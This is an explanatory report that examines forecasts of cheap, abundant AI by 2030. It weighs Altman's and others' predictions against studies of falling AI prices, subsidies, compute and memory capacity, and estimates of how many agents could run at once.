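# Cheap and widely available AI by 2030: the forecasts and the evidence for them

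## The prediction and what it assumes

Several leading figures in technology predict that AI will become so cheap and easy to get that most people can have an idea worked out and carried out for them. The best-known version comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that intelligence and energy, which he described as "ideas, and the ability to make ideas happen", will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He argued that a shortage of both has long held back human progress. For 2030 itself, he predicted more modestly that one person will be able to get much more done than in 2020 and that many people will find ways to benefit.

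Altman predicted abundance during the 2030s, which could mean as late as 2039, rather than by 2030. His prediction for 2030 would hold even if AI stayed expensive and abundance had not arrived, as long as it made programmers several times faster. He also expected experts in software and art to remain much better than novices, provided the experts embrace the new tools.

### Basic terms

A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which developers adjust by training it on text, images and other data. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Models read and write text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and companies charge for most AI use by the token. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models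 at a given time.

Most frontier models run only on computers that their developers own or rent, and customers use them through an app or a website. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model.

An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task with many steps. A chatbot that only answers questions can help someone develop an idea, but carrying it out takes an agent, and often other people too.

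### How abundance is supposed to come about

Altman's argument rests on self-reinforcing processes. AI speeds up AI research, and revenue from AI pays for more data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run models. Later, once people have built the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means, those robots might run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

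Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall "eventually" to near the cost of electricity, as machines take over building data centres. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar would buy the electricity for about 20,000 such queries. That figure is for chatbot exchanges in 2025, and an agent that works for hours uses far more electricity. Altman gave no date for the convergence, which depends on robots, the most tentative part of his timetable. He wrote only that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

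He also attached conditions. Abundant energy is half of the prediction, and he added in a parenthesis that people also need good governance if they are to have "anything else". Near the end of the essay he proposed first solving alignment, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The next step is to make superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He introduced these steps as what "the best path forward might be", so he recommends wide distribution more than he forecasts it. Companies have cut prices and widened access without waiting for anyone to solve alignment.

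Altman has a commercial interest in this forecast. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), a largely sympathetic commentary in the newsletter Faster, Please!, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and interpreted the essay partly as an attempt to calm fears about jobs. Its author saw signs of a short timeline in chief executives' statements and investment flows, but not in broad economic data, business adoption or the behaviour of financial markets. These observations date from mid-2025 and cannot settle what happens by 2030, but they are a reason to check the parts of the forecast separately and to put little weight on Altman's confidence.

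### Similar predictions

Four months earlier, in *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 100,000 over five years, and a $100 job would cost a tenth of a cent. Moore's law, the trend in computer chips that Altman describes as a doubling every 18 months, gives a factor of about ten over the same period.

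The words "a given level" matter because last year's best performance can become very cheap while this year's best stays expensive. A forecast of cheap AI therefore has to specify whether people will need the older level or the newest one. The gap follows from another of the three observations, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Equal steps in ability then require equal multiples of resources: if one step takes ten times as much, two steps take a hundred times as much. In this essay Altman looked ahead to 2035, when anyone should be able to call on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025.

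Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a narrower prediction about expertise on American television in February 2025. He said that great medical advice and great tutoring will become "free, commonplace" over the next decade, according to TheWrap's *Bill Gates Predicts We Won't Need Humans 'For Most Things'*. He has since become more pessimistic. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he wrote in August 2026 that AI will be either the greatest equalizer ever invented or "the worst source of injustice", and said that a net negative outcome was very likely on the current course. His doubts concern who will benefit, and he has not lowered his estimate of the technology. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, from December 2026, he called it "totally misleading" to expect AI to affect society the way personal computers and the internet did.

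Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance". As Lichtenberg reported in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (2026), he expects a new golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, between 2036 and 2041. The abundance he describes would come from science, in the form of cures, new materials and cheaper energy, and people could benefit from these without using AI themselves.

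In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. His definition does not cover what the AI would cost or who may use it.

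Altman himself gave a more everyday example of acting on an idea in an October 2026 interview, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. He described watching children of eight or ten make complete video games from ideas no adult would have had, and said a full 3D game now takes ten minutes. This is an anecdote, and a favourable case, because a game made for friends exists entirely on a computer, needs no licence or supplier, and does little harm if it has faults.

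### "Too cheap to meter"

*The Gentle Singularity* closes with the claim that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". A month later, Fortune (2025) quoted Altman saying it looked as if "we're about to deliver on" this.

The phrase comes from nuclear power. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in New York that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. Writers still disagree about whether Strauss meant fission, the process in today's reactors, or fusion, on which the United States was then working in secret. Neither has made electricity that cheap, and people still pay for it by the kilowatt-hour. Utilities built many fission plants, but in the United States construction costs rose steeply and orders for new reactors had stopped by the end of the 1970s. Fusion does not yet supply power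 to households.

Nuclear electricity was expensive mainly because of the plants, since uranium makes up a small part of its cost. AI has a similar cost structure. Each query uses little electricity, but the chips and buildings are expensive, so a low running cost does not guarantee a low price. The comparison is unfair to Altman in one respect, because Strauss spoke before any commercial nuclear industry existed, whereas AI prices had already fallen a long way by 2025.

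"Too cheap to meter" also does not have to mean free. A seller can charge a flat fee once counting units is not worth the effort, as many telephone companies did with calls. Altman sets the floor for the price of intelligence at the cost of electricity, which suppliers still meter.

### Price, access, use and results

A slogan about metering concerns only price. The larger prediction also covers whether people will be allowed and able to use AI, whether they will use it, and what effects that will have. Altman addressed all of these in a few sentences in an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He said OpenAI would put superintelligence "in the hands of everybody" and make it "super abundant and super cheap", and that people would then figure out how the world gets better.

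In Gates's example of medical advice, a good diagnosis could cost a fraction of a cent and still not help the patient. She needs a phone, a connection, a service that operates in her country and language, and perhaps a law that lets an AI system order a test or prescribe a drug. Even then, she may not ask, or may not trust the answer. Altman expects this kind of reluctance. He told Cowen that people may want the human doctor even where the AI doctor is better, and that society may take much longer to become comfortable with AI than AI takes to become competent. If the patient does ask and believes the answer, her recovery still depends on a pharmacy with the drug in stock, or on a surgeon.

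Evidence about one of these things is therefore weak evidence about the others. We can't tell how many people use a product from its price, or what they got done from the number of users.

### The chain of assumptions

For most people to be able to have their ideas carried out by around 2030, six premises have to hold.

1. Prices keep falling. The relevant price is that of a completed task. A cheaper token helps little if an agent spends a thousand times as many tokens on a job as a chatbot spends on an answer.

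2. Companies build enough computing capacity. Billions of people with agents at work would need chips, memory, data centres and power on a scale that does not yet exist. Cowen asked Altman what single thing he would want more of in order to have more computing power, and Altman answered "Electrons". He expected natural gas to ease the shortage in the short term, and fusion and solar power to dominate in the long term.

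3. Developers release the best models widely, or open-weight models follow close behind. Safety concerns, government restrictions and commercial strategy can all get in the way. Altman's wish to see alignment solved first would itself be a reason for delay, and in October 2026 he was still describing the safe confinement of superhuman models during testing as an unsolved problem, according to Cheeky Pint.

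4. People and organisations take the models up. In October 2025 Altman said that 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and he suspected that the share might reach 30% a year later.

5. AI can carry work through to a result. In *Three Observations* Altman imagined a future software agent that handles tasks of up to a couple of days but needs "lots of human supervision and direction" and is surprisingly bad at some things. A person with an idea and no training might struggle to supply that supervision.

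6. The gains are large and widely shared. Altman doubts that this will happen unaided. He wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and floated the idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI use. He also expects some scarce things, such as land, to rise in price, and told Cowen that AI has no direct way to make housing cheaper anytime soon.

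These premises interact, which makes some of the evidence hard to interpret, most clearly the evidence of slow uptake. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described two fast exponential curves, one for the models' capability and one, lagging behind it, for their diffusion through the economy. Patel suspected that "diffusion" is an excuse. He argued that AI should be easier to take on than the people firms go to great trouble to hire, because it can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy a model it has already vetted. If firms still make little use of AI, he reasoned, the more likely explanation is that the models cannot do the work.

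Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It is very easy to set up, yet large enterprises adopt it many months later than start-ups do, because they have to satisfy their lawyers, pass security and compliance checks and provide it to all their staff. Both can buy the same product, so this is good evidence that organisations cause part of the delay. It is harder to tell how much of the low use in other kinds of work has the same cause, because programming is among the things AI does best.

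The six premises are also less likely to all hold than any one of them is. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all six together about 26%. But partial failures would have quite different effects. If only the last premise failed, AI would still be abundant, but its owners would keep most of the gains. If developers held back their best models for a year, most people might hardly notice, as long as the older models could already do what they wanted.

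## Price records: how fast AI gets cheaper

Prices are the best documented part of the forecast. Developers post what they charge per million tokens, web archives keep the old price pages, and research groups run the same benchmarks on successive models. But estimates of the yearly price drop range from about 40% to more than 90%, mainly because researchers hold different things constant when they compare years.

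### The price of a fixed level of performance

A *fixed-performance price* is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. For example, to find the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, a researcher gives the exam to many models and counts the tokens each uses per question. Multiplying that count by the developer's price per token gives a cost per question. Many models can be set to reason for longer or shorter before answering, and each setting has its own score and cost. The researcher then picks the cheapest option that scores at least 75%. Repeating this for later dates produces a series of prices for the same level of performance from different models.

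Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold fall each year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the price of the same GPQA Diamond score at two dates. In January 2025 OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three OpenAI models, matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

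The price in that example fell 725-fold in 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, which is well above the average. Part of the fall seems to come from one pricing decision. Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens at its launch in July 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). On 30 July OpenAI cut both prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, according to the software developer Willison (2026). The example's $0.0004 would buy at most 67 output tokens at the launch price and about 330 at the later one. About 330 is much more plausible for a hard science question, so the 725-fold fall probably includes this fivefold cut.

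The rate also depends on the subject. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Some prices barely change for a long time and then drop. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 before falling sharply in mid-2026. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to when a particular job will become affordable.

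How long a level of performance has been available matters even more. When a model first reaches a level, the price of that level falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found a similar contrast when they grouped models by GPQA Diamond score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If an older model already meets someone's needs, they can expect further savings, but at well below the headline rate.

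Other studies that count tokens used as well as token prices give broadly similar figures. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. CatalystNeuro's company blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used costs per task from Artificial Analysis and put the fall over the year to August 2026 at about 30-fold. Altman's figure in *Three Observations*, tenfold a year, lies within this range. The much larger numbers that sometimes circulate come from older work. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* gave 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, but it compared prices per token and so did not account for newer models that use many more tokens.

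Roodman and Bye also compared AI with earlier technologies. They estimate that AI's price has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973. TechSpot pointed out that the comparison is uneven because the computing series stops in 2001 and the detailed AI series starts only in 2023. Batteries took from 1991 to 2024 to become about 100 times cheaper. At 13-fold a year, AI would become 100 times cheaper in less than two years, but no one has yet observed it keeping up that pace for even a decade.

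### A price index for the whole market

Fixed-performance studies follow the cheapest model at each score. To measure how AI prices in general have changed, a statistical office needs one figure that covers everything on sale and separates changes in price from changes in quality. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied the two main methods for doing this to the same 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models.

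A *matched-model* index follows each model's own price from month to month and averages the changes. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens for a model, then launches a much better one at $9 and leaves the old price alone. The index stays flat because the new model has no earlier price to compare with, even though customers can now get far more for less money.

A *hedonic* index uses a statistical estimate of what quality is worth. Zhu first combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number for each of 782 models, and then fitted an equation of this form:

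log price = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability. The month effect measures how high prices are in that month for models of equal capability, so the change in this effect between months is the quality-adjusted price change. In the example, if a model as good as the new one would have cost $20 given the earlier month's prices, the new model's launch at $9 counts as a fall of 55%.

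From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40% a year. The average posted price of the models in the comparison rose by about 7% a year, so all of the quality-adjusted fall came from sellers offering more capable models at similar prices.

The 40% figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. It also depends on how far apart the capability scale places the models. Ten older benchmarks link early models to recent ones. Zhu could test nine of them, and on six, scores shifted with the models' release year in a way that suggests some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changes the models' ranking, but it lowers the estimated value of an improvement and makes the index fall more slowly. Across three ways of handling measurement error, with and without the suspect benchmarks, the central estimates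 range from annual falls of 29% to 59%, and Zhu does not know which is right.

The fall also came in steps. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, just after sellers launched cheap and capable models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini before February and GPT-5 mini and nano before September. From January to July 2026, the index's central estimate is a rise of about 5%, though the data are also compatible with a fall of 17%. This is the best evidence that the decline may have paused, but it covers a short period. OpenAI also cut Luna's price by 80% one day before the end of July, so the index probably includes little of that cut. Adding August would make the yearly fall considerably steeper, but Zhu left that month out because its prices come from a different source.

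### Why the two measures differ

A 13-fold fall is a fall of 92% a year, far more than 40%. Part of the difference is that Zhu's main index covers the price of a token, while Epoch's figures cover the price of an answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025 GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost only about threefold, so each token had become nearly three times as expensive. An index of token prices can adjust for the better model, but it doesn't capture the saving from using 38 million fewer tokens.

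The studies also weight models differently. Epoch's researchers assume a buyer who switches at once to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu's index counts every listing, including models that hardly anyone uses. Zhu also had 2025 usage records for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many developers' models. In that small set, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 21-fold a year with more weight on the most-used models. Data from one marketplace in one year are too limited to correct the main index, but the result suggests that buyers move towards the models whose prices fall fastest.

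Choosing the cheapest model explains only part of the gap. Zhu found that the lowest token price fell by 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% a year among those above the 75th percentile. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from models using fewer tokens, and some from the scores and years each study covers.

Zhu tried to repeat the quality-adjusted calculation for completed tasks by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. One version of the index rose, another fell, and every interval included no change, so the data do not establish a decline per task. They also cannot rule one out, because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months, and the series include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data. Zhu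 has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

The prediction about 2030 depends on the price of a finished job, so Epoch's measure is more relevant to it. The measure's weakness is that it uses exam questions and puzzles as substitutes for the job.

### What makes prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better methods on prices from the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. They used open-weight models, which any company can host, so no seller can charge much more than the model costs to run. If the price of a given level of performance falls among these models, it is probably because they have become cheaper to run.

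The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 5.3 a year among the best-value models of all kinds and 4.6 among the open-weight ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the factors were 11.7 and 4.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference largely to competition reducing the profit margins of companies that keep their models closed. They then adjusted for hardware, because the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43. Dividing the open-weight factor of 4.6 by 1.43 leaves about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, meaning better training, better data and more efficient ways of running a model.

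The threefold figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond after the hardware adjustment. When the researchers included every open-weight model, not just those that offered the best value at the time, the unadjusted price fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval included a possible rise. They argue that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed, and that these models are poor evidence of the best available price. This is reasonable, but it also means that customers who choose a model for reasons other than value may save much less.

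Some well-known methods make models cheaper to run. Developers train a small model to imitate a large model's written reasoning, a technique called *distillation*. They also train models to reason more briefly and find ways to do less calculation for each token. Epoch AI also gave reasons why this progress might slow down. Below some size, a model may be unable to act as a capable general agent, however well its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured price falls may be partly an effect of the tests. That caution applies most to long and varied work, which carrying out an idea usually requires.

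### Do investors pay part of the bill?

Prices may also be low because investors cover AI companies' losses. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, argued that AI differs from batteries or DNA sequencing because its backers let companies lose a lot of money while they build the technology. If so, part of the price fall is a subsidy to customers. Lehr expected the price curve to be much flatter with the losses added back in. Prices could rise once investors want a return.

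Prices have also fallen for open-weight models, which suggests that AI is getting cheaper to run. A company that hosts someone else's model has no training costs to recover, but it still has to pay for chips and electricity. This evidence is incomplete because hosts can also sell below cost to win customers. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that large Chinese companies are fighting a price war that pushes token prices down.

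OpenAI attributes its July price cuts to efficiency gains. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the cuts as gains passed on to customers, and *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) refers to improvements in the models and in how the company runs them. In the passage that Willison quoted, OpenAI says its own model rewrote the core code that carries out the calculations, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. That saving is much smaller than a price cut of 80%. Other improvements may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower margin.

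Subsidies can explain only part of the fall in prices. If prices fell 13-fold a year without any improvement in the technology, a seller that broke even at the start would be charging 8% of its costs after one year and 0.6% after two. No investor could fund such losses across a whole industry. Subsidies can still make today's price too low, however. Suppose AI companies charge half of what their service costs, and then have to double their prices. Technical progress would cancel the increase in about three months if it cut prices 13-fold a year, but would take about 16 months at 40% a year. The objection is therefore much stronger if the slower rate is the true one.

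### Why bills rise while prices fall

Many customers pay more for AI each year, mostly because they buy better performance, even though the price of any given level of performance keeps falling. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their hypothetical example, if computing becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better answer needs 100 times as much of it, the best answer becomes 10 times more expensive. When the researchers held spending constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

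Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, sees long reasoning as a lasting cost. Developers increasingly improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Ord argues that this helps mainly by teaching models to make use of longer reasoning. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but long reasoning has to be paid for every time. Epoch AI replied that Ord looked only at models that were the best of their day, and that the same performance soon becomes cheaper. If it costs $50,000 to reproduce a complicated piece of software with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall brings the price to $500 after two years. Both can be right, because Ord is describing the cost of the newest abilities, while Epoch AI is describing what happens to that cost as the abilities get older.

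The best model can cost much more than one that is nearly as good. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. Sol cost $1.04 per task, about a third as much as Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. Difficult tasks can cost far more. Gundlach and colleagues cite OpenAI's late 2024 attempt at ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, in which its o3 model used about $3,000 of computing per task.

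List prices are also a poor guide to what a particular job will cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) reports tests of eight leading reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, including competition mathematics, programming and work with tools. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more over all the tasks. The main causes were differences in how long the models reasoned and how many steps they took. Even the same model on the same question could use 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens in one run as in another. A person with one project and a small budget can't average out this variation over thousands of jobs, as a business can.

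Ramp, a platform that American businesses use to manage spending, calculates the average price they pay per million tokens. Roytburg reported that this average fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the drop partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing cheaper and simpler models. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's average isn't adjusted for quality, so it would fall if enough customers moved to cheaper models, even if no seller cut its prices.

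In the spring of 2026 some firms encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that an engineer earning $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth. By the summer companies were setting cheaper models as the default. Even then, the 1% of firms on Ramp that spent the most on AI were paying about $7,200 per employee per month, which very few individuals could afford. The switch to smaller models is more hopeful, because it suggests that a lot of office work does not need the newest and most expensive ones.

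### From 2026 prices to 2030

Compounded over four years, the yearly rates lead to very different prices. The table applies them to one task that costs $1 at the end of 2026 and another that costs $1,000, and gives the price of each at the end of 2030, assuming the work stays the same.

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | $1 task in 2030 | $1,000 task in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Average over five benchmarks, Roodman and Bye | $0.00004 | 3.5 cents |
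| 5-fold | Low end of the range in Gundlach and colleagues | $0.0016 | $1.60 |
| 40% | Token prices adjusted for quality, Zhu | $0.13 | $130 |
| None | Same index, January to July 2026 | $1 | $1,000 |

For the small task, the difference between the first two rows doesn't matter in practice, since both prices are close to zero. Even 13 cents would be cheap for most people in rich countries, though not for someone who lives on a few dollars a day and needs many such tasks. The rate matters much more for the large task. Depending on the rate, an agent that works for days to build a product might cost less than a cup of coffee by 2030 or still cost more than many people earn in a week.

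None of the four rates is a safe forecast. The 13-fold average mixes new levels of performance with older ones, and a task that AI could already do in 2024 belongs with the older ones. Prices for levels about two years old fell 4.7-fold a year, and at that rate the $1 task would cost $0.002 in 2030, close to the second row. The 40% rate is for token prices, so applying it to a task assumes that the task will take as many tokens in 2030 as it does now, which is probably too pessimistic. Zhu warns that a rate from such a short and uneven period supports no forecast. For work that AI could already do well in 2026, a fall of around fivefold a year seems a reasonable middle assumption, though there is a real chance that it will be slower.

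The cost of a completed task can also include more than the AI. Another reader of Roodman and Bye, writing as Mira, pointed out that real work needs retries, checks and often a person's approval, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than the price of the AI. If an AI does a job for $1 and someone spends $20 worth of time checking it, making the AI free would lower the cost from $21 to $20.

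## Chips, memory and power: how much AI could run by 2030

For most people to have AI agents working for them by 2030, companies need to build enough machines as well as cut prices. If an agent cost one cent an hour but the world had chips for only ten million agents, then once those were all in use, the next customer would have to wait or outbid someone else. A seller that runs short of capacity can raise its prices, limit how much each customer uses, or give some customers a smaller model.

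### Rationing in 2026

AI companies already ration their services. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Anthropic has reduced usage quotas at peak hours and offered customers incentives to work at quieter times. Most subscriptions have kept their nominal price, but companies have added more expensive tiers, such as the $200 ChatGPT Pro plan alongside the $20 Plus plan. A smaller quota at the same price is in effect a price rise that doesn't show up in lists of token prices.

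To see whether the shortage would get worse, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Together they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to process first. That is 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for each person on Earth.

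The researchers put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so supply may still have been sufficient. But they found that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. Their demand range also covers only software engineers, and assumes that the roughly 14 million who use AI daily would use it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Demand would be far higher if billions of people had their own agents.

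The tenfold growth rate is less certain than the supply figure. It is based on the total tokens processed by Google and by all providers, which combine large and small models, and falling prices caused some of the growth. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push up the price of the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller ones that soon match today's best. Most people would then get new abilities later than businesses do.

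### Why memory matters so much

An AI chip keeps the model's parameters in *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. When a request arrives, the processor reads all of its text at once, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch the parameters from memory again, along with the *KV cache*, a stored record of the conversation so far. While writing, the processor usually spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

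Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so it needs about 0.87 milliseconds to fetch them all once. One fetch can serve many users, and operators therefore handle requests in batches. If each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, Epoch AI calculates the time spent moving data as roughly:

time = 868 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × B

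The first term is the time to fetch the parameters 1,000 times, which is the same for one user as for hundreds. The second is the time to fetch each user's own record. A single user would occupy the whole rack for almost 0.87 seconds. With 800 users, the batch takes about 1.27 seconds, or 1.6 milliseconds per user. Above about 870 users, the processor becomes the limit, and larger batches no longer reduce the time per user. These are ideal speeds, and the researchers lowered their final estimates to match tests on real machines.

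Agents are harder to serve than chatbots because they keep long records of files, instructions and earlier steps. When the researchers raised the text read per request from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the output of the same chips fell from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reported that agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans, and that agents mostly reread text they have already processed. Operators can store the record to avoid processing it again, but that takes up memory. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, long sessions use so much high-bandwidth memory that operators have to move records to slower memory and disks.

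### How many agents could run at once

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), Li and Bye estimated how many AI agents the world will be able to run at the same time. They started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, since memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 this memory would be enough for, then multiplied that number by how many agents one such chip can run at once. They count each uninterrupted session in Claude Code or a similar product as one agent.

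Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Agents can work 168 hours a week, so they would supply as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye compare only hours, and an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's.

The estimate depends most on the choice of model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that is much cheaper to run, the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents, between 11 and 58 times as many as with frontier models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. Researchers can test an open-weight model like DeepSeek's on real chips. Developers of closed models publish little about their size or design, so outsiders must infer how many agents a chip can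 support from indirect evidence, such as the cost of an hour of agent work. That probably explains part of the fivefold range for frontier models.

In an earlier rough calculation, Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The newer range is narrower, but it is still best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

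This estimate is also a maximum, because it assumes that every chip runs agents, when companies need many of their chips to train models and do research. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye conservatively assumed that 20% of capacity serves paying customers. At that share, customers would have about 7 to 34 million frontier agents. Delays in building data centres could also keep some chips out of use until after 2027.

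### How fast capacity is growing

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit calculations per second, grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure combines chip sales with an index, introduced by Li (2026) in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. If a new chip calculates twice as fast but moves data four times as fast, an agent limited by memory bandwidth (how much data the chip can move each second) speeds up by more than twofold. According to Epoch AI, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year.

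The 4.6-fold rate is more relevant to agents but covers only one year. Data on raw computing capacity go back further, and they show that growth has slowed. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But that average includes an exceptional 2023, when the capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that these additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

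### Extending the trend to 2030

Li and Bye's count runs through 2027, which leaves three years of growth until the end of 2030. Over those three years, capacity would grow about 97-fold at a rate of 4.6-fold a year, or about 18-fold at 2.6-fold a year. The table gives the resulting hours per person at both rates, starting from the range of 33 to 171 million agents and assuming a population of roughly 8.5 billion.

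| Yearly growth | Frontier agents at the end of 2030 | Agent hours per person per day, all chips | Agent hours per person per day, 20% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 3.2 to 17 billion | 9 to 47 | 1.8 to 9.4 |
| 2.6-fold | 0.6 to 3 billion | 1.6 to 8.5 | 0.3 to 1.7 |

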